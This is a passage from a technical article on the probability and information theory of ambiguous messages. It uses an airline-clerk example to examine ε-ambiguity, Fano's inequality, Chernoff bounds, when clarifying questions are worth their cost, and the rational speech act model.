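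Merging can also help with strings of messages. In *Coding Partitions*, Burderi and Restivo (2007) study codes that are not uniquely decodable and group their codewords into classes so that the receiver can still decode the sequence of classes. For example, if we add a codeword 2 for complaints to the code {0, 01, 10}, the receiver may be unable to tell whether 010 is a list and a cancellation or a purchase and a list, but can always tell where the requests stop and a complaint begins.

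### Whether a larger set of intentions reduces ambiguity

Jiao and colleagues state a result that seems to conflict with the effect of splitting. They define a message's ambiguity as one minus the highest posterior probability of any intention in Θ. Their Proposition 6 is that if Θ₁ is contained in Θ₂, a message is no more ambiguous with Θ₂ than with Θ₁. They explain that a broader set offers more candidates for the dominant intention.

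The proof keeps all the posteriors the same and changes only the set of candidates from which the highest is taken. On this reading the proposition is correct, since adding candidates cannot lower a maximum. For "Boston, please", the posteriors of L, B and C are 0.6, 0.375 and 0.025. If the set contains only B and C, the highest posterior is 0.375 and the ambiguity is 0.625. If it also contains L, the ambiguity falls to 0.4. For clerks who hear the same travellers, 0.625 is the error rate of one who can guess only "buy" or "cancel", and 0.4 is the error rate of one who can also guess "list".

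However, Jiao and colleagues also describe the result as being about priors that cover more intentions. A different prior changes the posteriors, which must again add up to 1. If no traveller ever wants a list, and B and C keep their relative frequencies, their joint probabilities stay in the ratio 0.15 to 0.01. B then has a posterior of 0.15/0.16, or about 0.94, and the ambiguity is about 0.06. Adding L raises the ambiguity to 0.4, so the proposition fails in this form.

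The opposite inequality does not hold in general either. If two intentions are equally probable after a message, the ambiguity is 0.5. Adding a third that is 98 times as probable as either of them lowers it to 0.02. How much a new intention changes the posteriors depends on how often speakers have it and how often they use the message when they do.

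## Messages that fix their intention with high probability

A slip of the tongue by one traveller in 10,000 is enough to break the exact condition, so Jiang adds a weaker one for natural languages. A speaker draws an intention θ₀ and produces a message x, which must satisfy

q(θ₀|x) ≥ 1 − ε(x), with 0 ≤ ε(x) < 1.

The number ε(x) measures how ambiguous the message is. A speaker can lower it by adding details or choosing a better expression. Jiang calls a language ε-ambiguous if every message in it meets the condition with some ε below 1. Setting ε to 0 gives the exact condition again.

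### Two readings of the condition

In the formula, θ₀ is the intention that the speaker actually drew. Taken literally, this causes a problem when speakers with different intentions use the same message, because ε(x) depends only on the message and so must cover the least probable of those intentions. If a traveller who says "Boston, please" wants to buy a ticket, θ₀ is B, which has a posterior of 0.375, so ε(x) must be at least 0.625. If the traveller wants to cancel, θ₀ is C, which has a posterior of 0.025, so ε(x) must be at least 0.975. The message therefore counts as 0.975-ambiguous, although a clerk who guesses L is right 60% of the time.

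If one ε below one half has to cover every intention and every message it can produce, then each message can come from only one intention, and the language is unambiguous. If two intentions could both produce x, each would need a posterior of at least 1 − ε, which is more than one half, but their posteriors cannot add up to more than 1. More generally, k intentions can share a message only if k(1 − ε) ≤ 1, so even an ε of 0.9 allows at most ten.

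Unless ε must be small, the literal condition excludes very little. Any intention that can produce x has a posterior above zero, so some ε(x) below 1 satisfies the condition. The only exception is a message that infinitely many intentions can produce, because their posteriors come arbitrarily close to zero and no ε(x) below 1 works for all of them.

Jiao and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the speaker out of the definition. Their measure of ambiguity depends only on the dominant intention:

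ε(x) = 1 − max q(θ|x), with the maximum taken over every θ in Θ.

A dominant intention always exists, even if Θ is infinite, because only finitely many intentions can have a posterior above any given positive number. Two intentions can tie for the highest posterior only if the message's ambiguity is at least one half. "Boston, please" now has an ambiguity of 0.4 whoever says it. The travellers' language as a whole is 0.4-ambiguous, because its ε must be at least as large as the ambiguity of its most ambiguous message.

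This definition allows a small amount of ambiguity but gives a weaker guarantee, because the dominant intention is the speaker's own only with probability 1 − ε(x). Of the 400 travellers who say "Boston, please", 160 want something other than a list. A theorem that a language model's replies suit the dominant intention guarantees nothing for those 160.

The misunderstandings also fall unevenly on speakers. A clerk who always guesses the dominant intention understands all 600 travellers who want a list, but misunderstands 150 of the 300 who want to buy and 10 of the 100 who want to cancel. If 99% of travellers want a list, 1% want to cancel, and all of them say "Boston, please", the message has an ambiguity of only 0.01, but the clerk misunderstands every traveller who wants to cancel.

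Jiang's writing supports both readings. The 2023 paper calls the requirement the "dominant condition" and argues that people can misinterpret almost any message in a natural language, though only with small probability. This fits the dominant-intention reading, since a small ε on the literal reading would rule out misinterpretation altogether. Jiang's 2026 blog post *Natural Languages as ε-Ambiguity Languages* defines θ₀ as the intended meaning and then describes it as the dominant one. The intended and dominant meanings are the same only when the speaker has the most probable intention.

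### The condition as odds

If the dominant intention θ₀ has a posterior of at least 1 − ε, its joint probability with the message is at least (1 − ε) q(x). All the other intentions together have at most ε q(x). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds in favour of θ₀:

q(θ₀, x) / [q(x) − q(θ₀, x)] ≥ (1 − ε)/ε.

For "Boston, please", the odds are 0.24/0.16 = 1.5, which equals 0.6/0.4.

Jiang derives the formula (1 − ε)/ε in an appendix, then rounds it to 1/ε and presents the rounded version as exact in the main text. The rounded value is always 1 higher. This hardly matters when ε is 0.01 and the values are 99 and 100, but it does when ε is 0.4 and they are 1.5 and 2.5. If ε is the message's actual ambiguity, the odds equal (1 − ε)/ε, which is less than 1/ε, so the inequality in the main text is false. Jiang's proof of the bound on a language model's replies uses the rounded version,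 but the bound also follows from the correct one.

The odds compare the dominant intention with all the alternatives combined, so a message can be highly ambiguous even when one intention is far more probable than each of the others. For example, if one intention has a posterior of 0.1 and 900 others have 0.001 each, the first is a hundred times as probable as any other, but the message has an ambiguity of 0.9. The blog post argues that cooperative speakers make the intended meaning far more probable than an alternative one. Even if they do, ε(x) may still be large, because there may be many alternatives.

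By Bayes' rule, the odds that a speaker has a given intention after sending a message equal the odds beforehand times the ratio of how often speakers with that intention use the message to how often other speakers do. The rarer the intention, the higher this ratio must be to reach a given ambiguity. An ambiguity of 0.01 requires odds of 99. The odds that a traveller wants to list flights start at 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so travellers who want a list must use the message at least 66 times as often as the others do. The odds that a traveller wants to cancel start at 0.1/0.9, so the ratio must be at least 891.

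### The lowest error rate a listener can achieve

A listener's rule assigns a guess to each message. Suppose the rule assigns the intention g(x) to the message x. The guess is right with probability q(g(x)|x), which cannot exceed the highest posterior, 1 − ε(x). Averaging over all messages gives

probability of error ≥ Σ q(x) ε(x), with the sum running over every message.

A listener who always chooses the dominant intention achieves equality, so no rule does better. Guessing at random does not help, because the probability that a random guess is right is a weighted average of the posteriors, which cannot exceed the largest of them.

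The lowest possible error rate is therefore the average ambiguity of the messages. In the airline example it is 0.40 × 0.4 + 0.60 × 0 = 0.16, so even the best possible clerk, human or machine, misunderstands 160 of 1,000 travellers on average.

Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, study the same problem in statistics, that of choosing among M explanations of some data. They compare the lowest possible error rate with the error rate from ignoring the data and always choosing the explanation with the highest prior probability. A clerk who heard nothing and always guessed L would be wrong 40% of the time, so listening removes more than half of the errors.

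A clerk can reach 0.16 without knowing the exact probabilities, as long as they know which intention is most likely for each message. A clerk who wrongly believed that most people saying "Boston, please" wanted to buy would guess B and misunderstand 250 of the 1,000 travellers.

Some listeners choose at random in proportion to the posteriors. After "Boston, please", such a clerk would guess L 60% of the time, B 37.5% and C 2.5%. The clerk would be right with probability 0.6² + 0.375² + 0.025², or about 0.50, and the overall error rate would be about 0.20. Sason and Verdú give a bound by Cover and Hart which implies that this method's error rate is never more than twice that of the best rule.

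The limit of 0.16 applies to a clerk who hears one message, makes one guess and knows nothing else about the traveller. Sason and Verdú also consider guessers who may make several guesses and succeed if one is correct. A clerk who responds to "Boston, please" by offering both a list and a ticket fails only the 10 travellers who want to cancel, so the error rate falls to 0.01.

The limit also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose the airline loses two units when the clerk fails to serve a buyer and one unit for any other mistake. After "Boston, please", guessing L has an expected loss of 2 × 0.375 + 0.025 = 0.775, while guessing B has one of 0.6 + 0.025 = 0.625. The clerk should then guess B, even though this produces more misunderstandings.

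### What conditional entropy adds

The ambiguity of a message depends only on the highest posterior, whereas entropy also depends on how the rest of the probability is divided among the other intentions.

Before a traveller speaks, the three intentions have an entropy of 1.30 bits. "Boston, please" lowers it to 1.11 bits, mainly by making a cancellation much less likely, even though guessing L is no more reliable than before. This weakens Jiang's argument that a message which meets neither condition is gibberish, because such a message can still be useful.

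Averaged over all four messages, the remaining entropy is 0.44 bits, so the messages remove about 0.85 of the initial 1.30 bits.

Shannon calls conditional entropy "equivocation" and explains it by imagining an observer who sees both what a sender transmitted and what the receiver recovered, and who sends corrections over a second channel. Over a long series of transmissions, the observer can correct almost all the errors if this channel carries as many bits as the equivocation, but not if it carries fewer. For 1,000 travellers, a supervisor who knew all their intentions would need to send the clerk about 440 bits to correct the 160 misunderstandings. There are more bits than misunderstandings because the supervisor has to indicate which guesses were wrong and, for each, whether the traveller wanted to buy or cancel.

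### Fano's inequality

If messages leave a lot of uncertainty, listeners must make errors. Fano's inequality, named after the information theorist Robert Fano, expresses this in numbers. For M possible intentions and a listener with error rate e,

H(θ|x) ≤ h(e) + e log₂(M − 1).

Here h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a guess is wrong.

The proof in *Quantum information theory* introduces a variable that records whether the guess was wrong. At the airline's desk, one can picture it as a supervisor who corrects the clerk in two steps:

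1. The supervisor tells the clerk whether the guess was right. This takes at most h(e) bits on average.
2. If the guess was right, no uncertainty remains. If it was wrong, at most M − 1 intentions are left, and identifying the correct one takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits. This happens with probability e.

The two steps remove all the uncertainty that the message left, so together they must supply at least H(θ|x) bits.

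In the airline example, M is 3 and the best clerk has an error rate of 0.16. The right-hand side is 0.63 + 0.16 × 1 = 0.79 bits, which is above the conditional entropy of 0.44. The inequality also gives the lowest error rate compatible with 0.44 bits, about 0.071. Someone who knew only the entropy and the number of intentions could therefore conclude that every clerk misunderstands at least 7.1% of travellers. The true minimum, 16%, is more than twice as high.

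According to Sason and Verdú, the inequality becomes an equality exactly when every message has the same ambiguity and all the intentions other than the dominant one are equally probable. The travellers' language meets neither condition, because all its ambiguity comes from one message, and after that message buying is fifteen times as probable as cancelling.

The inequality is useless if Θ is infinite, because log₂(M − 1) is then infinite too, and Jiang assumes only that Θ is countable. *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory* (2018) explains that extending the inequality to countably infinite sets requires additional conditions.

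Even when Θ is finite, a message can have low ambiguity and considerable entropy if Θ is large. If a message has an ambiguity of 0.01 and there is only one alternative to the dominant intention, its entropy is 0.081 bits. With 7 × 10²¹ equally likely alternatives, about as many as the ways CHRONUS could label a 13-word sentence, the entropy is 0.81 bits, but the listener is still wrong only once in a hundred times. Sason and Verdú cite an example in which the error rate approaches zero and the conditional entropy does not.

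### Upper limits on ambiguity

Fano's inequality shows that high entropy forces errors. Jiao and colleagues prove a result in the opposite direction, that low entropy keeps ambiguity low:

ε(x) ≤ 1 − exp(−H), where H is the entropy of the posteriors for x, in nats.

A nat is the unit of entropy based on natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. The proof starts from the fact that no posterior probability exceeds 1 − ε(x), so −ln q(θ|x) is at least −ln(1 − ε(x)) for every intention. The entropy is the average of −ln q(θ|x), weighted by the posterior probabilities, so it is also at least −ln(1 − ε(x)). Rearranging gives the bound.

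After "Boston, please", the entropy is 0.77 nats, so the bound is 1 − exp(−0.77), or about 0.54. The actual ambiguity is 0.4. The bound equals the ambiguity if all the intentions that could have produced the message are equally probable. With four such intentions, both are 0.75.

Sason and Verdú list the same bound for the average over all messages, with conditional entropy in place of H. They also give an older bound, under which the lowest error rate is at most half the conditional entropy in bits. Both bounds give 0.5 at one bit, but the older one is tighter below that and Jiao and colleagues' is tighter above it. The following table applies the two to the airline example, first for "Boston, please" alone and then for all four messages together.

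| Quantity | "Boston, please" | All messages |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the intention after the message, in bits | 1.11 | 0.44 |
| Lower limit on the error rate from Fano's inequality | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Lowest error rate (the ambiguity) | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Upper limit, half the entropy in bits | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Upper limit, 1 − exp(−entropy in nats) | 0.54 | 0.26 |

The limits leave a wide range because languages with the same conditional entropy can have very different error rates. Two other languages, each with three intentions and a conditional entropy of 0.44 bits, show this. In one, every message leaves one intention with a posterior probability of about 0.93 and the other two equally likely. The best listener is wrong 7% of the time. In the other, 56% of the messages are unambiguous and 44% leave two intentions equally probable. The best listener must guess after the ambiguous messages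 and is wrong 22% of the time overall.

### Conditional entropy is not the average ambiguity

*Natural Languages as ε-Ambiguity Languages* includes the equation

H(θ|x) = E[ε(x)],

where E stands for the average over messages. This is incorrect. In the airline example, the left-hand side is 0.44 bits and the right-hand side is 0.16. The two sides do not even have the same units, since measuring entropy in nats instead of bits changes the left-hand side to 0.31 but leaves the right-hand side at 0.16.

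Whether entropy is measured in bits or nats, the equation holds only if both sides are zero, and the language is then unambiguous. By Jiao and colleagues' argument, the entropy after a message is at least −ln(1 − ε(x)) nats, which is greater than ε(x) whenever ε(x) is above zero. The figure in bits is larger still.

Shannon warned against a similar mistake in 1948. In his example, a channel carries 1,000 binary digits a second, zeros and ones are equally common, and noise changes one digit in a hundred. The receiver gets 919 bits of information a second, which is 1,000 minus the conditional entropy of 81 bits a second (0.081 per digit). Subtracting only the ten errors would give 990, which is too high because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. Shannon's description of equivocation as measuring "average ambiguity" may cause confusion here, because he used the phrase for entropy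 rather than an error rate.

A different kind of entropy does determine the error rate exactly. Sason and Verdú define the conditional entropy of order infinity, H∞(θ|x), as the logarithm of 1 divided by the average highest posterior. It satisfies

E[ε(x)] = 1 − exp(−H∞(θ|x)),

with the entropy in nats. For the travellers, the average highest posterior is 0.84. H∞ is therefore about 0.17 nats, and the formula gives 0.16. Ordinary conditional entropy is never smaller than H∞, which is why substituting it gives an upper limit instead of the exact value.

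The blog post uses the incorrect equation to argue that every natural language must have small but nonzero ambiguity. The argument fails even with the correct equation, because it first infers from Shannon's coding theorem that an efficient communication system must leave some conditional entropy unless its messages become arbitrarily complex. But Shannon proved that, with suitable encoding, a sender can transmit information at any rate up to the channel's capacity with as little equivocation as desired. Some equivocation is unavoidable only when the rate exceeds capacity, and it is then at least as large as the excess.

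The last step, inferring that ε(x) is small because H(θ|x) is much smaller than H(θ), is also invalid. Suppose intentions have an entropy of 100 bits and every message reduces it to 5 bits by leaving 32 equally probable intentions. The messages remove 95% of the uncertainty, but a listener who must choose one of the 32 is still wrong about 97% of the time.

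## How further messages reduce ambiguity

After saying "Boston, please", a traveller may say something else, and the clerk can use both messages. According to Jiang's Proposition 1, if a speaker produces two messages independently from the same intention, with ambiguities ε₁ and ε₂, their combined ambiguity is ε₁ε₂. Two messages with an ambiguity of 0.1 each would have a combined ambiguity of 0.01.

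*Natural Languages as ε-Ambiguity Languages* extends this product rule to any number of messages and claims that the theory "predicts (and proves)" it. However, the proof contains an error, and the rule is false in general.

### The error in the proof

"Independently" means that, for a given intention, the wording of one message has no influence on the wording of the other. The joint probability is therefore

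q(θ, x₁, x₂) = q(θ) q(x₁|θ) q(x₂|θ).

The prior appears once because the speaker draws only one intention.

Jiang's proof begins correctly by writing the posterior of the true intention, given both messages, as 1 minus the sum of the posteriors of all the other intentions. It then incorrectly replaces each of those other posteriors with the product q(θ|x₁) q(θ|x₂), which counts the prior q(θ) twice because each factor contains it. That product would be the probability that two speakers who drew their intentions separately both have the intention θ.

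The proof therefore confuses two separate speakers with one speaker who sends two messages. Suppose there are two possible intentions and two speakers, each of whom sends a message with an ambiguity of 0.1. A listener who guesses the dominant intention for each speaker is right about both with probability 0.81, about only one with probability 0.18, and about neither with probability 0.01. The proof subtracts only the 0.01 from 1, so it counts the 0.18 as success. But a single speaker cannot have two different intentions at once, so those cases should be excluded. The error probability is then 0.01/0.82, or about 0.012, and even that is correct only if the two intentions have equal priors.

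### The corrected rule

Dividing by the extra prior gives the correct posterior, up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

q(θ|x₁, x₂) ∝ q(θ|x₁) q(θ|x₂) / q(θ).

Suppose there are only two intentions, the true one θ* and a rival θ′. If each message gives θ* a posterior of 1 − ε, the odds against it after that message are ε/(1 − ε). The odds after both messages are

odds against θ* = [ε₁/(1 − ε₁)] × [ε₂/(1 − ε₂)] × [q(θ*)/q(θ′)].

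With ε = 0.1 for each message, the separate odds are 1/9, and the result depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior of the true intention | Ratio of its prior to the rival's | Combined odds against it | Combined ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/9 | 1/729 | 0.0014 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1/81 | 0.012 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1/9 | 0.1 |

If each of two messages alone would give the true intention a posterior of 0.9, their combined effect depends on the prior. With a prior of 0.9, neither message provides any evidence, so the posterior stays at 0.9 after both. With a prior of 0.1, each message is strong evidence for the true intention. With a prior of 0.99, each is evidence against it, and together they lower its posterior to 0.45, making the rival intention more probable.

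In this example, the product rule's upper limit of 0.01 holds only if the true intention has a prior of at most 0.45. Jiao and colleagues criticise Jiang's theory for ignoring imbalances in the prior, an omission that explains the largest errors. But even with equal priors the correct figure is 0.012, so the rule is still slightly too optimistic.

With more than two intentions, one calculates the odds for each rival separately and adds them. The combined ambiguity may then be lower than the product rule gives. Suppose three intentions are equally common, and one message gives them posteriors of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, while another gives them 0.9, 0 and 0.1. Each message rules out the rival that the other left open, so the combined ambiguity is zero.

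Jiang also tested the effect of additional messages on a small language model trained on artificial languages. For the ambiguous languages, adding messages with the same intention brought the model's predictions closer to the true distribution for that intention. The corrected rule predicts this too. The experiment could not reveal the missing ratio of priors, because its six intentions were equally common in the long run.

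### A second "Boston, please"

Suppose a traveller says "Boston, please" twice, choosing the words independently each time. The joint probabilities are 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.096 for a list (L), 0.3 × 0.5² = 0.075 for a purchase (B) and 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001 for a cancellation (C). Dividing by their sum, 0.172, gives posteriors of about 0.56, 0.44 and 0.01. The repetition raises the ambiguity from 0.40 to 0.44, whereas the product rule gives 0.16.

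Repeating the message makes the intention to buy (B) more likely relative to wanting a list (L), because buyers use these words more often. Each repetition multiplies the odds of L against B by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so the odds fall from 1.6 after the first message to 1.28 after the second and 1.02 after the third. After the fourth, they are about 0.82, and B is the dominant intention.

A particular message can therefore make things worse, but the ambiguity falls on average. After the first "Boston, please", the clerk can expect the following:

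| Next message | Probability | Ambiguity after both messages |
|---|---|---|
| "Boston, please" | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Explicit request for a list | 0.36 | 0 |
| Explicit request to buy | 0.19 | 0 |
| Explicit request to cancel | 0.02 | 0 |

The average is 0.43 × 0.44, or 0.19, which is less than half of the original 0.40.

Jiao and colleagues prove in their Proposition 7 that the expected ambiguity never rises. An intention's current posterior equals the average of its possible posteriors after the next message, weighted by the probability of each message. A clerk who guessed L regardless of the next message would therefore still be right 60% of the time, and can do at least as well if allowed to change the guess after hearing it.

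The proposition also gives a condition under which a particular message cannot raise the ambiguity. The dominant intention must stay the same, and no other intention may make the new message more probable than the dominant one does. The second "Boston, please" fails this condition because it is more probable under B than under L.

However, the expected ambiguity does not have to fall. Suppose the dominant intention has a posterior of 0.9 and its only rival has 0.1. Speakers with the dominant intention say "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4, and speakers with the rival intention do the reverse. A "yes" lowers the ambiguity to 0.07 and a "no" raises it to 0.14. The same intention is dominant after either answer, so the listener's guess does not change and the expected ambiguity is still exactly 0.1.

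### Many independent messages

Several such weak messages can change the guess, and with enough of them the error rate approaches zero. To see how fast, consider two intentions, θ and θ′, and a run of n independent messages. The best listener is wrong when the speaker has the less probable of the two, so each run contributes the smaller of its two joint probabilities to the error rate. The smaller of two positive numbers a and b is never more than aˢb¹⁻ˢ for any s between 0 and 1. Adding up all possible runs gives

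error rate ≤ q(θ)ˢ q(θ′)¹⁻ˢ × [Σ q(x|θ)ˢ q(x|θ′)¹⁻ˢ]ⁿ, with the sum running over single messages.

Each message multiplies the bound by the number in square brackets, while the priors appear only once, outside the brackets. Choosing s to minimize the bracketed number gives λ. *Distinguishability and Accessible Information in Quantum Theory* gives the resulting Chernoff bound as λⁿ, which holds for any priors. The Chernoff information, −ln λ, measures how easy it is to tell the two message distributions apart.

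If speakers with one intention say "yes" 90% of the time and speakers with the other say it 10% of the time, λ is 0.6. Ten messages are enough to bring the bound below 0.01. If the figures are 60% and 40%, λ is about 0.98 and getting the bound below 0.01 takes 226 messages.

*Applications of Information Theory* (2016) also describes the Chernoff information as the distance from each message distribution to a compromise distribution equally far from both. Distance here means relative entropy, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. In the example with 90% and 10%, the compromise is half "yes" and half "no". Most long runs that mislead the listener are close to this mix, because it is the most likely kind of run that fits the wrong intention as well as it fits the right one.

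With more than two intentions, the pair that is hardest to tell apart determines how fast the error rate falls in the long run. Park and Lee (2026), in *Optimal Regret Exponents for Bayesian Statistical Decision Problems*, give the classical result that the error rate shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the smallest Chernoff information of any pair. At the airline's desk, the hardest pair to tell apart is L and B, for which λ is 0.4. The lowest possible error rates after one to five independent messages are 0.16, 0.076, 0.038, 0.015 and 0.006.

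From the fourth message on, the error rate is almost exactly 0.6 × 0.4ⁿ, where 0.6 is the prior of L. By then, a clerk who has heard only "Boston, please" guesses B, so nearly all the errors involve travellers who want a list but have never explicitly said so. If the priors of L and B were swapped, the error rate would eventually be half as high, but each message would still multiply it by 0.4.

Park and Lee extend the result to listeners who choose an action instead of naming an intention. The rate depends only on which actions are best for which intentions, not on the sizes of the losses. For example, if a clerk can offer two services at once, the error rate is 0.01 after one message and 0.001 after two, and it keeps falling by a factor of ten with each message.

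### Copies and other dependent messages

These results assume that the messages are independent for a given intention. In general, a second message multiplies the odds between two intentions by

q(x₂|x₁, θ) / q(x₂|x₁, θ′).

The probability of a second message depends on the first message as well as on what the speaker intends. If a computer fault sends a traveller's message twice, the second copy arrives with probability 1 whatever the traveller wants, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posteriors stay the same.

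A listener who mistakes copies for independent messages can become far too confident. With two equally common intentions, ten copies of a message with an ambiguity of 0.1 together still have an ambiguity of 0.1. A listener who treated them as independent would calculate odds of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one, in favour of the dominant intention.

When people repeat themselves, the second message may fall somewhere between an exact copy and an independent message. Suppose that half of the travellers who say "Boston, please" repeat it out of habit, whatever they want, and the other half choose their words afresh. The expected ambiguity after the second message is then 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.19, or about 0.30. Jiao and colleagues' Proposition 7 also covers such cases, because it does not require the messages to be independent. In the extreme case of an exact copy, the expected ambiguity stays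 the same.

Dependence can also make a second message more useful. If the traveller always responds to a puzzled look from the clerk with an explicit sentence, that second message removes all the ambiguity.

### When a clarifying question is worth its cost

The clerk can ask a question to influence what the traveller's next message is about. The answer depends on both the question and the traveller's intention, so the clerk can choose a question whose answers distinguish between the intentions that matter. But questions take time, and the traveller may find them annoying.

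Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, compare the benefit of a question with its cost, using an idea from decision theory. Let U(θ, a) be the benefit of action a to a speaker with intention θ. Without asking, the best the listener can expect is

V = max Σ q(θ|x) U(θ, a), with the sum running over intentions and the maximum taken over actions.

For each possible answer, the listener updates the posteriors and recalculates V. The value of the question is the average of these new values, weighted by the probability of each answer, minus the current V. A listener who can ask only one question should ask it if its value exceeds its cost.

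If a correct guess is worth one unit and a wrong one nothing, V is 1 − ε(x), and the value of a question is the expected fall in ambiguity. Suppose travellers answer truthfully. After "Boston, please", the clerk could ask one of three questions:

| Question | Expected ambiguity after the answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you want to cancel a ticket?" | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| "Do you want to buy a ticket?" | 0.025 | 0.375 |
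| "Do you want a list, a purchase or a cancellation?" | 0 | 0.400 |

Asking about a purchase is worthwhile if asking adds less than 0.375 units of loss. If the airline loses two units instead of one when it fails a buyer, the question lowers the expected loss from 0.625 to 0.025 units, so its value rises from 0.375 to 0.6.

For a question that reveals the intention completely, the rule is simple. If every misunderstanding costs ℓ and the question costs c, the listener should ask when

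ε(x) > c/ℓ.

This is why a fixed confidence threshold works badly across tasks. Dong and colleagues tested their method on a guessing game in which identifying an animal earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease earned 10. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the rule gives thresholds of 0.05 for the animal and 0.005 for the disease.

The method relies on probabilities estimated by a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, it scored 5.01 in the game, against 3.65 for the best tuned alternative. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, whereas never asking would have scored 0. If the probabilities were accurate, asking only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty would do at least as well on average as never asking, so the model's estimates must have been wrong unless the result was due to chance.

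#### Information that changes nothing

A question can provide a lot of information and still be useless. If half of all travellers prefer window seats, asking a traveller about seats gives the clerk one bit of information but doesn't help the clerk decide whether to print a list or sell a ticket. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes that a question has no positive value if its answer doesn't change the listener's beliefs, what the listener may do, or the value of later actions. An answer that changes the listener's beliefs still has no value if the best action stays the same and no further messages will follow.

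Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, compared the two criteria on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. Using GPT-5.4-mini, they found that methods based on reducing uncertainty gave answers about as good as those from their own value-based method, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

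A listener who looks only one question ahead may ask too few questions. In the earlier example with posteriors of 0.9 and 0.1, a single "yes" or "no" never changes the guess, so each question on its own has a value of zero. Yet six more "no" answers than "yes" answers would make the rival dominant. If questions took almost no effort, asking many of them would be worthwhile, but a listener who values them one at a time would never start. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this limitation.

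#### Acting first and accepting corrections

The clerk can also learn by acting. If the clerk prints a list straight after "Boston, please", there is a 0.6 probability that the traveller wants it. Otherwise the traveller objects and says what they want. Let k be the loss from a wrong action and its correction, and c the loss from asking which of the three services the traveller wants. Acting first has an expected loss of 0.4k, while asking always has a loss of c, so asking is better only if k is more than 2.5 times c. The loss from an unwanted list is probably too small to justify a question, but the loss from an unwanted non-refundable ticket is probably large enough.

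Nguyen-Hien and colleagues account for possible corrections when they calculate the value of acting. In their experiment with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, they compared a version where the assistant's first answer was final with one where the simulated user could correct it. When corrections were possible, their method asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. Both numbers rose with every other method they tested.

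## Why speakers and languages leave messages ambiguous

In the airline example, half of the travellers who want to buy a ticket say only "Boston, please". The two-step model does not explain why, because it takes the message distribution, q(x|θ), as given. Researchers have explained this distribution by speakers anticipating what a listener will infer, the effort of speaking, differences in what speaker and listener expect, and conflicts between what they want.

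### Speakers who anticipate the listener

The rational speech act model derives the message distribution from the speaker's expectations about the listener. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, used it for a game in which a speaker refers to one of several objects with a single word. *Practical introduction to RSA* (2021) describes three layers of inference in the basic model:

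1. A literal listener gives equal probability to every object that the word describes. If word w describes n(w) objects, each has a probability of 1/n(w).
2. The speaker prefers words that would lead the literal listener to the right object and that take little effort to say.
3. A pragmatic listener treats the speaker's choices as the message distribution and applies Bayes' rule.

For the second layer, Frank and Goodman's *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012) gives the utility of a true word as

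U(w) = ln(1/n(w)) − D(w),

where D(w) is the effort of saying it. The probability that the speaker chooses w is proportional to exp(αU(w)). The number α measures how rational the speaker is. At α = 0, the speaker picks at random among the words that describe the object. The higher α is, the more consistently the speaker picks the best one.

Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, all equally likely, and the possible words are "blue", "green", "square" and "circle", which all take the same effort. "Blue" describes two objects, so a literal listener who hears it gives each a probability of 0.5. A speaker who means the blue circle has a better word, "circle", while a speaker who means the blue square has only "blue" and "square", which are equally good.

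| Object the speaker means | Word | Probability at α = 1 | Probability at α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | "blue" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Blue square | "square" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Blue circle | "blue" | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Blue circle | "circle" | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Green square | "square" | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Green square | "green" | 0.67 | 0.94 |

A pragmatic listener who hears "blue" gives the blue square a posterior probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.33) = 0.60 at α = 1 and about 0.89 at α = 4. The message's ambiguity therefore depends on the speaker's rationality, and falls from 0.40 at α = 1 to about 0.11 at α = 4. Over all four words, the best listener is wrong 33% of the time if the speaker picks true words at random, 22% at α = 1 and 4% at α = 4. The error rate approaches zero as α increases, even though two of the four words still describe two objects each.

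The prior can outweigh this reasoning. If the circle has a prior of 0.6 and each square 0.2, a listener who hears "blue" at α = 1 should guess the circle, which has a posterior of 0.67.

#### How well the model predicted people's answers

Frank and Goodman recruited 745 people online and showed each of them three objects. One group of 206 bet on which word a speaker would use for a marked object. A second group of 263 learned that a speaker had used a particular word and bet on which object it referred to. To measure the prior, the researchers told the remaining 276 people only that the speaker had used a word they didn't know. Each person bet by dividing 100 points among the options.

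The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the speakers' average bets and at 0.99 with the listeners'. Many of these predictions were easy, because a listener who knows the words will bet nothing on a green object after hearing "blue". When Frank and Goodman left out all predictions of 0 and 100, the listeners' correlation fell to 0.87, which still accounts for about three quarters of the variation. They had fixed α at 1 in advance, so they could not have improved the fit by adjusting it. The prior alone predicted the listeners' bets poorly, with a correlation of 0.19 that was not statistically significant.

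The experiment used single words from a short list, in scenes that everyone could see completely. It also compared averages, and an average bet of 60 points on the blue square could mean that everyone bet 60 points, in line with Bayes' rule, or that 60% of people bet everything on the square and 40% bet everything on the circle.

#### Inferences the basic model misses

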